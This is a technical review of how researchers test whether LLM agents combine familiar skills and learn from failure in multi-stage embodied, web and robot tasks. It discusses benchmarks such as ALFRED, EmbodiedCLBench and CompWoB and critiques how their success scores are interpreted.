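# Evaluating whether LLM agents generalise compositionally and learn from failure in multi-stage embodied tasks

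## What is being tested, and the terms the tests use

An LLM agent is a large language model, with or without vision, that chooses actions in a loop and sees their results. Many agents work only with text or software. Others do embodied tasks, which means they act through a body in a physical or simulated space, such as by fetching and heating food in a simulated kitchen or stacking bowls with a real robot arm. Some tests describe the space only in words, and success in a kitchen described this way is weaker evidence about robots than success in a real kitchen.

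Embodied tasks usually take several stages, and the later stages depend on the earlier ones. Researchers want to know whether LLM agents can solve new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. They also want to know whether agents do better after failing. This is on-the-fly learning, in which an agent improves during use from its own experience, in most studies with the model's weights fixed. Both abilities matter in practice because nobody can train a household robot on every kitchen and every request it will meet, so it has to combine old skills in new ways and learn as it works.

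### One task, three abilities

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a collection of household tasks in a simulator, gives the example "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". The agent has to find a knife, slice a potato, heat a slice in the microwave and put it on the counter. The agent can hold only one object at a time, so it must also put the knife down before it can carry the slice, a step not stated in the instruction.

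An agent might bring three separate abilities to this task. The first is combining known parts, as when an agent that has sliced bread and heated a mug must slice and heat the same object for the first time. The second is recovering within an attempt. For example, the agent fails to put the slice into the microwave because the door is shut, so it opens the door and tries again. The third is doing better on a later attempt. For example, the agent runs out of time searching every cupboard for a potato, then goes straight to the fridge on the next attempt.

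Some actions cannot be undone, so an agent sometimes cannot recover within an attempt and can succeed only by starting a new one. If the task is to put a clean apple in the fridge and the agent slices the only apple, the attempt has failed. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem with real robot arms in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, when a gripper squeezed the curved lid of a pen and launched it out of reach.

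A single success score mixes all three abilities. ALFRED's main score is 1 if every object ends up in the position and state the task requires, and 0 otherwise. Its second score, goal-condition success, gives partial credit. The potato task has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and carries a cold slice to the counter meets two of the four. Shridhar and colleagues also tested sub-goals one at a time. They moved the agent through an expert's actions up to the start of a sub-goal, then asked it to complete only that sub-goal.

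Even these finer scores can be misread. In familiar rooms, one of the 2019 baseline models averaged 68% on single sub-goals but completed only 3.7% of whole tasks. That is only slightly worse than we would expect from an agent with no special weakness at combining skills. The tasks have 7.5 sub-goals on average, and 0.68 to the power of 7.5 is about 0.055, so such an agent would finish only 5 or 6% of them. This calculation treats the sub-goals as independent, which is not quite true. *Dissecting Embodied Abilities in Multimodal Language Models through Skill-level Evaluation and Diagnosis* (2025) makes a related criticism of a later benchmark, whose overall success rate does not separate the skills within each task.

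### The loop around the model

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and action loop. Some papers, including *AgentSpec* (2026), call it a "scaffold". The same model can get different results with different harnesses. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attempted 25 manipulation tasks three times each with each of two harnesses. With one harness, it succeeded in 49.3% of attempts and solved 19 tasks at least once; with the other, it succeeded in 45.3% and solved 14. The difference in successful attempts is three out of 75 and may well be chance. The difference in tasks solved looks much larger, but it comes from the same 150 attempts.

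An episode is one attempt at a task, from its starting state to success, failure or the step limit. A run is one independent repetition of an experiment. It starts with no memory of earlier runs and may contain many episodes. A task's horizon is the number of steps or skill calls it needs.

Step limits vary widely, even on related tasks. ALFRED stops an episode after 1,000 steps or more than ten failed actions, while *AgentSpec* allows 200 steps on seven tasks drawn from the same collection. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text version of the ALFRED chores, sets the limit at 50. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows 30 on ALFWorld. These limits are not directly comparable, because a single step may be as small as turning the camera or as large as heating a potato.

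The action limit can affect what a score measures. Leet and colleagues gave nine models 40 actions per trial on six tasks with real robot arms. The models rarely got stuck and could usually recover from a failed action, so scores on most tasks reflected how much each model could get done in 40 actions. Scores also depend on when success is judged. Leet and colleagues credit the furthest stage a model reached, even if it later undid its work, whereas ALFRED scores the final state. If a hot slice reaches the counter and then falls to the floor, the model would pass under Leet and colleagues' rule but fail under ALFRED's.

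### Levels of action

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four simulated environments, defines a low-level action as a command a robot can execute directly, such as "move forward 0.1 m". A high-level action is a sequence of low-level actions, aʰ = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ]. For example, "find a hand towel" consists of turning, scanning and moving closer. In practice, agents act through text commands, named skills or motor commands.

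Text commands are the most abstract. An ALFWorld agent reads a description of the room and writes a command such as "heat potato 1 with microwave 1". A prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten permitted commands: go to, take, put, open, close, toggle, heat, cool, clean and look. If a command fails, the reply is "Nothing happens", and the agent has to work out why.

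Named skills are worded similarly, but a simulated body carries them out and the agent usually sees images. The version of ALFRED in EmbodiedBench has eight kinds of skill, including "find", "pick up" and "slice". Pairing them with the objects in a scene gives the agent between 171 and 298 possible actions. This environment also returns possible reasons for a failure, which makes recovery easier than when the agent is told only "Nothing happens".

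With motor commands, the model itself produces the numbers. A typical command to an arm has seven: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) calls it "direct robot control" when a model writes such numbers as text, looks at the result and writes the next command. Software often still does part of the work. In the experiments of Leet and colleagues, for example, the models chose where the gripper should go, and software calculated the angle of every joint. When models had to control the joints themselves, *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports a success rate of 20%, or 40% when they produced several frames of movement at once. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) lists intermediate arrangements, in which the model instructs a separately trained robot policy, writes programs or sketches trajectories.

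The level of the commands given to a model has a large effect on its score. In *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models wrote robot-control programs, and their average success rose steadily as the researchers replaced basic commands with more convenient, human-designed ones. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in NetHack, a dungeon game that the models played through text. The 14 models' average progress through the game rose from 0.69% with basic moves to 1.98% with ready-made skills such as "explore". A high score with convenient commands is therefore partly due to the people who wrote the commands.

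Researchers still have a good reason to use named actions because, as *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) explains, they isolate planning from the noise of motor control. If an agent drops the potato, researchers can't tell whether it knew what to do next. But the results then leave out motor control, where models have changed quickly. In early 2025, the best model that Yang and colleagues tested averaged 28.9% on low-level manipulation. By October 2026, the strongest models in the trials of Leet and colleagues earned 45 to 48% of the available credit on real robot arms, and performance had been doubling about every 54 days since July. The tasks and scoring differ, so the two figures do not form a trend, but the early 2025 scores are out of date.

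### Where the environments came from

The idea of building hard tasks from named parts predates LLM agents. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small two-dimensional grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes, with instructions in simplified English. It lists 13 competencies, such as crossing a maze, unlocking a door or following a sequence of commands, and defines 19 levels by which competencies each requires. The levels form a curriculum, an ordered set of tasks in which earlier ones teach parts that later ones need. In the easiest level, the agent only has to cross one room, while the last, BossLevel, requires all 13 competencies.

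This makes it possible to state exactly what is new about a task. The SynthSeq level needs every competency except guessing that a door must be unlocked when the instruction does not mention it. A simpler level, GoToImpUnlock, needs that one. An agent that has mastered both levels has learned every competency BossLevel needs, but has never had to use them all together. The agents of 2018 were small networks that learned from large numbers of demonstrations or trials, and the BabyAI team mainly wanted to know how many they needed.

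ALFRED introduced household objects, camera images and human-written instructions. It has seven types of task in 120 rooms, and its expert demonstrations average 50 steps. At each step the agent picks one of 13 actions, and to handle an object it must also mark the object's pixels in the image. ALFWorld then paired six of the task types with a text game that follows the same logic, but left out slicing. Its rule-based expert splits a heating task into six sub-goals: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the destination, and put the object down.

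Shridhar and colleagues designed the text game to train agents for the simulator, and they measured how much performance dropped after the move. Their agent, trained on all six task types, solved 35% of text tasks in unfamiliar rooms. In the simulator it solved 10%, or 26% with perfect object recognition and automatic movement between places. Some of the drop came from physical constraints that the text game leaves out, such as a large pot not fitting into a small microwave. Most later work with language models uses the text version, where scores are much higher. *RoboAgent* (2026) lists GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at 83.6% in unfamiliar rooms. The same model scored 56.3% on the picture-based version in EmbodiedBench. The two versions share their source tasks but differ in actions and instructions, so the gap between these scores does not isolate the effect of visual input.

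### Learning with fixed weights

An agent whose weights stay fixed can learn across episodes only if something outside the model changes. Zhao and colleagues give a frame that fits most of the studies. Tasks x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on arrive in a stream. The model π attempts each with the help of an external store of experience S, and the attempt leaves a record τ of observations and actions:

τₜ ~ π(· | xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

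An updater U then revises the store:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, τₜ)

The store S usually starts empty. Studies differ in what S contains, how U revises it, and whether U's input includes whether the attempt succeeded. In a zero-shot test, the agent has no prior experience of the benchmark's tasks, so S holds nothing from them.

Two differences measure what the store is worth:

- Repair gain is success on retrying a failed task with the stored experience, minus success on retrying it without.
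- Transfer gain is success on held-out tasks with the stored experience, minus success on them without. A held-out task is one kept out of the learning phase and used only for testing.

The subtraction is needed because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. If an agent retries 100 failed tasks and solves 30 with its notes and 12 without them, the repair gain is 18 percentage points, because the other 12 successes can't be credited to the notes.

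Zhao and colleagues measure both repair and transfer, though they don't use these names. To measure repair, they freeze the store after each update, return the agent to the start of the failed task and allow one more attempt. To measure transfer, they test the agent at intervals on a fixed set of tasks, with updates switched off. On ALFWorld, this set has 134 tasks in rooms that never appear in the stream. Their main figure for retries is a success rate, which gives a repair gain only in the comparisons where they also run the retries with no experience.

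An agent can make one of these gains without the other. A note that the potato is in the fridge helps with one task in one kitchen, while a note that the microwave door must be open before food goes in should help in any kitchen. Whether a transfer gain is evidence of compositional generalisation depends on which tasks the researchers hold out. ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks are always in new rooms but may reuse a familiar pairing of object and destination, so they test whether a skill carries over to a new room. To test new combinations, researchers have to hold out tasks whose parts appeared in the stream but never in that combination.

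### Ways of keeping experience

The simplest store is the raw history, the full record of earlier episodes, which the harness puts into the model's prompt. This loses no information, but the prompt grows with every episode, and the model has to find the useful lines itself.

A written reflection is a short note in which the model records, after an episode, what went wrong or what to try next. The model reads the note before a later attempt, as in the 2023 system Reflexion. ReasoningBank, one of the systems that Zhao and colleagues test, collects many such notes and retrieves those that seem relevant to the current task.

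A skill summary gathers lessons into a document of general instructions, which the updater edits as the agent gains experience. *EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such summaries with raw histories on household tasks. The study also includes SkillOpt, which accepts an edit only if it raises success on a separate set of validation tasks.

Stored workflows are procedures kept for reuse. Agent Workflow Memory extracts routines from past episodes, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, saves working program code. Cupiał and colleagues distinguish two things that are now both called "skills". A code skill acts in the environment by itself until it finishes or meets something unexpected, while a skill file is advice that the model reads and may ignore. If a code skill raises the score, the code is doing some of the work that the model would otherwise have done.

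It also matters which model writes the store. Zhao and colleagues use the same model to act and to reflect. In *EmbodiSkill* (2026), which revises skill documents for household and navigation tasks, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct acts, while GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-flash writes the revisions. With Gemini-3-flash as the writer, the acting model reached 52.33% on the benchmark's Habitat household tasks, well ahead of the best system that relied on stored memories. Some of that gain may come from knowledge the second model passes to the first, so it may reflect teaching as well as learning from experience.

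## Tests that teach the parts and then set the combination

The most direct test of compositional generalisation has two phases. The agent first practises basic tasks, each with a few parts, and then gets an unseen task that combines those parts in a new way. For example, it might switch off a lamp in one practice task and shut a drawer in another, then get a task that requires both.

An agent can pass such a test without combining anything it learned. It may have been able to do the whole task before it practised the parts, so researchers also need to test it without practice. Practice may also have taught it something other than the parts, such as how the simulator's commands work. To check for this, researchers also need to test the agent after it has practised tasks that use the same commands but none of the parts.

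A failure on the combined task is also hard to interpret, because the agent may never have mastered one of the parts, or the combined task may have come with a longer instruction, a more cluttered scene or less time for each part. A fair test therefore checks that the agent can do each part alone, and keeps the scene, available actions, feedback and spare time per part the same in both phases.

In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) tested whether language models can combine constraints that they can already follow separately. They recorded scenes with a real robot and gave the models a text list of the objects in each scene, with instructions such as "Choose exactly 1 object: object_4; exclude object_2 and never inspect object_3." Each joint instruction has matching versions that apply one constraint at a time to the same scene. Their score, conditional composition success,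 is the share of joint tasks a model solves, counting only those for which it solved every single-constraint version.

Mistral-7B got 97.8% of the single-constraint instances right, but its conditional composition success was only 61.0%. For GLM-5, the figures were 99.4% and 81.8%. Qwen2.5-7B got only 64.5% of joint instances right overall but scored 100% on the conditional measure, because it failed only on joint tasks where it had also failed a part. An ordinary success rate would have made it look like the worst of the four models at combining constraints. Each answer was a single choice from a list, and no robot acted on it, so the study is more useful for its method than for its scores.

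### Household chores with practice

EmbodiedCLBench, which Huang and colleagues released in October 2026, applies the two-phase design to household chores. Its smallest unit is the atomic action, a single interaction with one object, such as switching off a lamp. Each atomic action takes three steps, in which the agent looks at the object, walks to it and operates it. Basic tasks have two atomic actions and take at least six steps, while advanced tasks have four and take at least twelve. The benchmark has 168 basic tasks in six categories, including operating appliances, placing objects and opening or closing furniture. Each of the 100 advanced tasks draws on two to four of these categories.

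Huang and colleagues used a closed-source version of the simulator TongSim, which made live testing impractical, so they tested agents on a graph of states for each task instead. Each state has a camera image and a list of possible actions, four in the published examples. One action follows the shortest path to the goal. The others are either detours, which work but take the agent off that path, or invalid actions, which the agent can't carry out in its current state. A language model wrote the options, and three people had to approve each item before it entered the benchmark.

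In one advanced task, the user is going to bed and wants the lamp off, the study desk open, the bedside drawer shut and an old remote control in the bin. The correct first option is a remark that the lamp is still glowing, which represents looking at it. Walking to the lamp is invalid because the agent hasn't looked at it yet. Recognising the right next step among four options is easier than inventing a plan, but the agent also has to follow the graph's conventions, which a sensible person might not guess.

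In the test phase, an agent may take three steps more than the shortest path, which allows nine steps for a basic task and 15 for an advanced one. In the practice phase, it may take six more than the shortest path. Huang and colleagues compared three conditions on the advanced tasks: no practice, practice on two related basic tasks with their full histories kept in the prompt, and practice on the same two tasks with only a skill summary that the agent wrote afterwards. They ran two models in each of four harnesses. The table gives success rates in per cent.

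| Harness | Model | Basic, no practice | Advanced, no practice | Advanced, full histories | Advanced, skill summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Qwen3.8-Flash | 58.9 | 8 | 44 | 33 |
| Hermes | GPT5.6-Terra | 53.0 | 11 | 16 | 34 |
| OpenClaw | Qwen3.8-Flash | 50.6 | 5 | 35 | 38 |
| OpenClaw | GPT5.6-Terra | 47.6 | 12 | 39 | 22 |
| Codex | Qwen3.8-Flash | 52.4 | 4 | 34 | 33 |
| Codex | GPT5.6-Terra | 54.8 | 11 | 52 | 26 |
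| Claude Code | Qwen3.8-Flash | 42.9 | 3 | 27 | 31 |
| Claude Code | GPT5.6-Terra | 51.8 | 9 | 31 | 25 |

Practice raised advanced success in every row. The transfer gain ranged from 5 to 41 percentage points with full histories and from 10 to 33 with skill summaries. With 100 tasks, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so many of the differences between rows may be chance. But with full histories, GPT5.6-Terra solved 52% of advanced tasks in Codex and 16% in Hermes, a gap too large to be chance. The model and the type of experience were the same, so something about how the harness handled that experience must have mattered a great deal.

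### What the basic scores predict

We can repeat the independence calculation from ALFRED because an advanced task contains as many atomic actions as two basic tasks. Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash solved 58.9% of basic tasks, so if successes are independent, it should complete two in a row 0.589 × 0.589 = 34.7% of the time. It solved 8% of advanced tasks without practice and 44% with full histories.

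The other rows look similar. The prediction ranges from 18% to 35%, every score without practice falls below it, and seven of the eight scores with full histories exceed it. The comparison is too rough to conclude that agents are bad at combining skills until they practise, or that practice more than fixes the problem.

The step limit accounts for much of the gap. Two separate basic tasks come with six spare steps in total, while an advanced task comes with three. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose the agent makes the right choice with probability p at every step, and each wrong choice wastes one step. A task with a shortest path of n steps then succeeds if at least n of n + 3 choices are right:

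P(success) = Σ C(n + 3, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁺³⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n to k = n + 3

A p of about 0.64 reproduces the 58.9% on basic tasks but gives only 16% on advanced tasks, less than half of the 34.7% from the first calculation. The observed 8% corresponds to a p of about 0.59, and the 44% after practice to about 0.74. On this model, the score is very sensitive to fairly small changes in how often the agent chooses well.

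The model is crude, since a detour can take more than one step and some tasks are easier than others. Huang and colleagues also tested this setup with no spare steps. The model predicts 3% for the agent with full histories, but the actual figure was 15%. Without practice, the agent solved nothing under this limit. Agents with practice did substantially better than those without at every limit up to six spare steps, so the tight limit can't explain the whole benefit of practice.

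If advanced tasks draw more heavily on the harder categories, the correct prediction is lower than 34.7%. Differences between rooms could raise it. For example, an agent that solves 80% of basic tasks in half the rooms and 38% in the others averages 59%, but it would complete two tasks in the same room 39% of the time on average.

A more fundamental problem is that the study reports the success rate on basic tasks only without practice. Practice probably helped with those tasks too. If it raised the rate from 58.9% to 66%, the agent would complete two in a row 44% of the time, which matches the observed score, even if it had not become any better at combining them.

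### Longer combinations

Huang and colleagues varied the number of atomic actions in an advanced task from three to six, using the same model and harness. Without practice, success fell from 28% at three actions to 4% at six. With full histories, it fell from 72% at three actions to 42% at four and 32% at six. With skill summaries, it was 26% at six.

They conclude that the benefit of practice is not very sensitive to difficulty, because the gain settles at around 30 percentage points. That conclusion depends on how one measures the benefit. With full histories, the gain shrank from 44 points at three actions to 28 at six, but the ratio between the two scores grew from 2.6 to 8. The lower score at six actions was 4%, which left it almost no room to fall further and helps keep the gap stable.

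The scores with practice still drop faster than compounding errors would predict. A 72% success rate on three actions implies about 90% on each, which would give 64% on four actions and 52% on six. Both actual scores were about 20 points lower. The step limit may again explain some of this gap, since the agent has only three spare steps however long the task is.

### Recombining skills or learning the interface

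Huang and colleagues interpret the gains as recombination, meaning that the agent learns skills from basic tasks and reuses them in advanced ones. Their own test of different amounts of practice casts doubt on this. They gave Qwen3.8-Flash between zero and six practice tasks in two harnesses. A single practice task raised success from 8–10% to 28–40%, but further tasks brought no consistent improvement.

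A basic task contains two atomic actions and an advanced task contains four, so one practice task can teach at most half of the actions an advanced task needs. If the agents were mainly learning individual actions, a second practice task should have helped noticeably, because it could have taught the other half. Instead, most of the benefit came from the first practice task, as we would expect if the agents were learning something that all the tasks share.

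The fixed order of looking, walking and operating is an obvious candidate. An agent that wants a lamp off will naturally choose to switch it off, and the graph will reject that choice if the agent hasn't first looked at the lamp and walked to it. One successful practice task shows the correct order twice. In a published basic task, the user is about to watch a film and wants the ceiling light off and the media cabinet open. The agent sees 24 options over six states, and 12 are invalid. Eight skip a phase, such as operating the light before walking to it, and the other four look again at something the agent has just looked at. An agent that knows the order can rule out all 12 without knowing anything else about lights or cabinets.

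The benchmark's wording probably makes this knowledge more valuable. Huang and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the options to disguise which phase each one belonged to, so that agents couldn't guess the answer from the text alone. This also makes the convention hard to work out in advance, which is likely to lower the scores of agents that haven't practised.

The agents' choices fit this explanation. With Qwen3.8-Flash, practice reduced the share of invalid choices by 13 to 20 percentage points across the four harnesses, while the share of detours rose by 3 to 8 points. The agents got much better at avoiding impossible actions, but it is less clear that they got better at choosing what to do next.

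Huang and colleagues did not run a control with unrelated practice. For the bedtime task, an agent in such a control could practise on a television and a cup, following the same three-step order but doing none of the four jobs in the later test. Suppose success is 8% without practice and 44% after related practice. If unrelated practice gives 40%, nearly all the gain comes from familiarity with the interface or the test in general. If it gives 12%, the content of the practice tasks matters. A simpler control would put the three-step rule in the prompt, without any practice.

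Even a clear advantage for related practice would not prove that agents recombine skills, because the related tasks may show them the same objects or rooms. Researchers would also need to test the parts alone after practice, as Liu and colleagues do. Agents may not master the parts during practice, since they fail about half of the basic tasks when they attempt them without experience, and a failed practice episode can still go into the history. The results are good evidence that agents with fixed weights learn something useful from one short episode, but only weak evidence that they recombine skills. Some of the remaining gain may also depend on what the models learned about household routines in training.

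### Web pages with more components

Web tasks show more clearly what happens as the number of parts grows, although they involve no body or physical space. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues, 2023) introduced the CompWoB benchmark, which joins two to eight simple tasks, such as ticking boxes or entering a password, with phrases like "and then". Agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 averaged 94.0% on the base tasks but only 24.9% on 50 combinations. Compounding errors can't explain a drop this large, because even if every combination had eight parts, a 94% success rate on each part would give 61% overall (0.94 to the power of 8).

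Smaller models fine-tuned on the base tasks scored lower on those tasks than the prompted agents, at 85.4%, but much higher on combinations, at 54.8%. That is close to the 53% expected from compounding over four parts. The prompts may partly explain the difference. Synapse, one of the prompted agents, rewrote the instruction and the page using methods its designers had tailored to individual base tasks, and there was no reason to expect these to suit a page containing several tasks. However, when an instruction mentioned the parts in a different order from the one in which the agent had to do them, the fine-tuned models' performance dropped by 23.8%, compared with 6.9% for the prompted agents.

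In *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the benchmark to 600 tasks and called the result CompWoB+. They combined ten kinds of web component into pages of three to eight components, with 100 tasks at each size. A typical instruction asks the agent to copy a value from a table, click a download button and select an option. The page is static, and the agent writes its whole sequence of actions at once. As the number of components rose from three to eight, success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini.

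The same independence calculation is useful here because the test has no step limit that tightens with length. A score of 85% on three components implies 94.7% on each, which predicts 65% on eight. The prediction for GPT-4o-mini is 92%. Both models scored about 46 points below their predictions. Something about having more components on one page made each component harder to handle.

Li and colleagues then had the agent create its own practice tasks. The agent splits the page and the instruction into parts, tries each part in an isolated copy, checks the result with a script and retries after a failure. Successful attempts go into the prompt as examples when the agent attempts the full page. With eight components, the success rate rose to 61% for Qwen3-8B and 88% for GPT-4o-mini, close to the 65% and 92% expected if success on each component were independent of the others.

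This suggests that the models could do the parts and that the crowded page was the main obstacle. But besides reducing clutter, the method gives the agent extra attempts, automatic checks, and examples containing working actions for the same page it is about to complete. By the end, the agent may only need to copy those actions in the right order. An embodied agent often couldn't rehearse this way, because it would have no duplicate of the kitchen to practise in.

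Neither model is representative of current agents, since Qwen3-8B is small and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Li and colleagues list Qwen3-8B at 12.1% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and quote 67.3% for GPT-5.5 on a similar version. The sharp decline on CompWoB+ shows that a model that handles the components well in smaller numbers can fail on crowded pages, but it doesn't show where a stronger model would start to fail.

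### Training on combinations

If agents struggle to combine familiar parts, developers can train them on combinations. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *CompoWorld* with simulated software services such as email, calendars and databases. Their tasks link five services so that the agent needs information from one to act in the next. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,000 examples that each used a single service, and another on 1,000 examples that combined several.

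On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across several applications, the untrained model scored 10.33%, the copy trained on single services scored 12.83%, and the copy trained on combinations scored 33.33%. On a test of banking support, training on single services lowered the score from 10.65% to 9.62%, while training on combinations raised it to 17.53%.

This model improved greatly with practice at connecting the parts but only slightly with more practice on isolated parts. The number of examples was equal, but the amount of training may not have been, because the combined tasks require at least seven visits to services and their examples are probably longer and richer. Unlike the practice phase in EmbodiedCLBench, this training changes the model's weights.

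### Earlier tests with robots and games

Two studies from 2024 used similar designs and reported near-total failure. Researchers still cite results from that period as evidence that models can't compose skills. Both studies are hard to interpret, for reasons that have little to do with how old the models are.

*ClevrSkills* (Haresh, Dijkman and colleagues, 2024) contains 33 simulated tasks for a robot arm on three levels. The 12 tasks on the lowest level teach skills such as picking, placing and throwing. The 15 on the middle level combine these skills to sort or stack objects, and the six on the top level combine them further, for example to sort objects by throwing them. The systems tested were robot policies trained on demonstrations, not prompted LLM agents. The best policy succeeded in 63% of attempts on the lowest level. Without training on the higher levels, no policy exceeded 1% on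 either.

The policies were too unreliable at the basic skills for the test to measure composition well. A middle-level task takes about nine successful uses of basic skills. At a 63% success rate per use, the best policy should complete a task 1.6% of the time, or about five times in 300 attempts (20 at each of 15 tasks). It never succeeded, which is only a small shortfall. Training directly on the middle-level tasks raised the best score on them only to 5%.

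*Baba Is You* is a puzzle game in which the player can change the rules by pushing word tiles around a grid. Cloos, Jens and colleagues (2024), in *Baba Is AI*, used a simplified version to test GPT-4o and two Gemini 1.5 models. The models saw ten example images with winning plans that covered three strategies: going to an object, making a rule and then going to an object, and breaking a rule and then going to an object. The test puzzles required a new sequence of breaking a rule, making another and then going to the object. All three models had low accuracy.

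The models only had to write the plan, so the test didn't involve motor control. Accuracy stayed low when Cloos and colleagues rotated the strategies, teaching three and testing the fourth each time. This makes a failure to combine strategies a less convincing explanation, because one of these tests only required going to an object, which is shorter than any of the strategies in its examples. The models also made errors unrelated to combining rules, such as naming objects that weren't in the image or describing a clear path as blocked. GPT-4o had no trouble going to the right object when all its examples showed that strategy, so the mixture of examples may also have contributed to its errors.

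Tests on real robots have since provided stronger evidence of a composition gap in trained policies. *ATOM-Bench* (2026) reports that the policy Pi0.5 scored 83.3% on separate skills with one type of robot arm but completed only 15.8% of held-out combinations. If the skill score works like a success rate, a task would need about ten skills in a row for failures on individual skills to add up to such a drop. Two other policies, LingBot-VLA and GR00T N1.6, scored above 60% on the separate skills and 3.3% on the combinations. The policies often completed some intermediate steps but failed to finish the task.

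LLM agents may not share this weakness to the same degree. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-Astra control a simulated two-armed robot directly, without robot-specific training. It completed a task from a new instruction that combined several skills, while two policies trained on robot demonstrations failed on the same instruction. GPT-6-Astra is a stronger model than either of the models tested in EmbodiedCLBench, and here it had to produce movements instead of choosing from a list.

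A single instruction is a very small test. In the broader benchmark, the agent succeeded on 73.2% of short tasks but only 27.3% of long ones. Yao and colleagues attribute its limits largely to physical execution, because it moved for long stretches without looking and had to judge points of contact from ordinary camera images. It was good at recognising objects and at recovering from mistakes within an episode. Its low score on long tasks may therefore be due more to trouble controlling the arms than to trouble combining skills.

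## Chains of dependent stages

In a chain, a later stage needs the result of an earlier one, as when an agent has to cut a potato before it can heat a slice. Most of the combined tasks described so far are closer to lists of separate jobs. The jobs in EmbodiedCLBench's bedtime task, for example, barely affect each other, since an agent that leaves a lamp on can still shut a drawer.

Sometimes a stage succeeds but still causes a later one to fail. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a bottle well enough to fetch it, but in a way that may not suit pouring. A test of fetching alone would count this grasp as a success.

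A task can be long without containing a long chain of dependent stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a hundred independent renames in a program with a change to a database that also requires changes to everything built on it. The renames involve more work, but the database change has more stages that depend on each other. The paper recommends that benchmarks report both the number of stages and the length of the longest dependent chain.

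### Finding where a chain broke

A final success score doesn't show where a chain broke. An agent that never finds the potato and an agent that drops the finished slice on the way to the counter both score 0. An agent may also get stuck at a later stage than the one where it made its mistake. If it picks up a sweet potato by accident, it can still slice and heat it, and only a check at the end will catch the error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures this delay in computer tasks by counting the steps between an error and the first step that uses the wrong result.

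A low score on a long task may also result only from failures compounding across stages, as with the sub-goals in ALFRED. Peng and colleagues imagine a coding agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it attempts them separately, so it should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, compounding alone can't explain the result. Its earlier edits may have damaged the program, for example, or it may have lost track of the goal or failed to recover from an early mistake.

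To detect such a gap, Peng and colleagues propose starting the agent at each stage from a prepared, correct state and measuring its success rate there, q. Multiplying these rates gives a prediction for the whole chain, which researchers can compare with the agent's actual success:

P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Horizon residual = ln(P(expected) / P(observed))

In the example, the residual is ln(0.41 / 0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero means the chain is as hard as predicted from its separate stages. A negative residual means the agent does better than predicted, perhaps because it repairs some of its own errors. The residual does not identify the cause of a gap.

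Inherited mistakes can have a large effect on coding agents. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct version of the program, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of household activities. The agent used trained robot policies for skills such as picking up an object or opening a door, and a vision-language model checked the result of each skill. When the simulator started from a clean moment in a human demonstration, the skills succeeded in 90 of 104 trials (87%). When each skill started where the previous one had left the robot, the agent completed an average of 19.5% of the steps in ten household tasks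 and almost never finished a task.

Compounding failures probably can't explain all of this. An agent that had an 87% chance of succeeding at each step and stopped at its first failure would complete about 44% of a 12-step plan on average. The tested agent averaged 10% on the three 12-step tasks, even though it could retry failed skills. The comparison is rough because the chains may use harder skills more often and the two scores were judged differently. For the chains, one person compared videos with a reference plan and gave no credit for other valid plans.

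Some failures occurred at the handoff between skills. A robot told to approach a can might stop as soon as the can was in view, too far away to grasp it. Rui and colleagues tightened the check so that the can had to be within arm's reach. The stricter check caught 12 more such failures, prompted 25 more attempts to move into position and allowed the robot to complete a radio-switching task it had otherwise failed. The most common problem, however, was that the policies couldn't carry out their skills from untidy starting positions. The low scores therefore reflect the robot policies more than the agent's planning.

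### MAGMA-Bench

*MAGMA-Bench* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, October 2026) largely removes this problem by leaving vision and motor control out of the test. The agent receives structured information about a simulated scene and calls skills such as "take", "put" and "clean". Software then moves one to three robots. The benchmark has 99 task specifications across 12 scenario families, including laundry, coffee-making and deliveries.

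Each specification has a clean version and at least one disturbed version. In the disturbed versions, the user may change the instructions midway or interrupt one job with another, skills may fail, and the robot may overlook objects. Some versions combine several of these. With three wordings of each version, the benchmark has 1,254 episodes.

Bernat and colleagues measure each task's horizon by the number of successful skill calls in an expert's solution to the clean version, which ranges from 10 to 90. Counting the agent's own calls would confuse the task's difficulty with the agent's mistakes. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, repeated failures can make a task that needs twenty operations take eighty.

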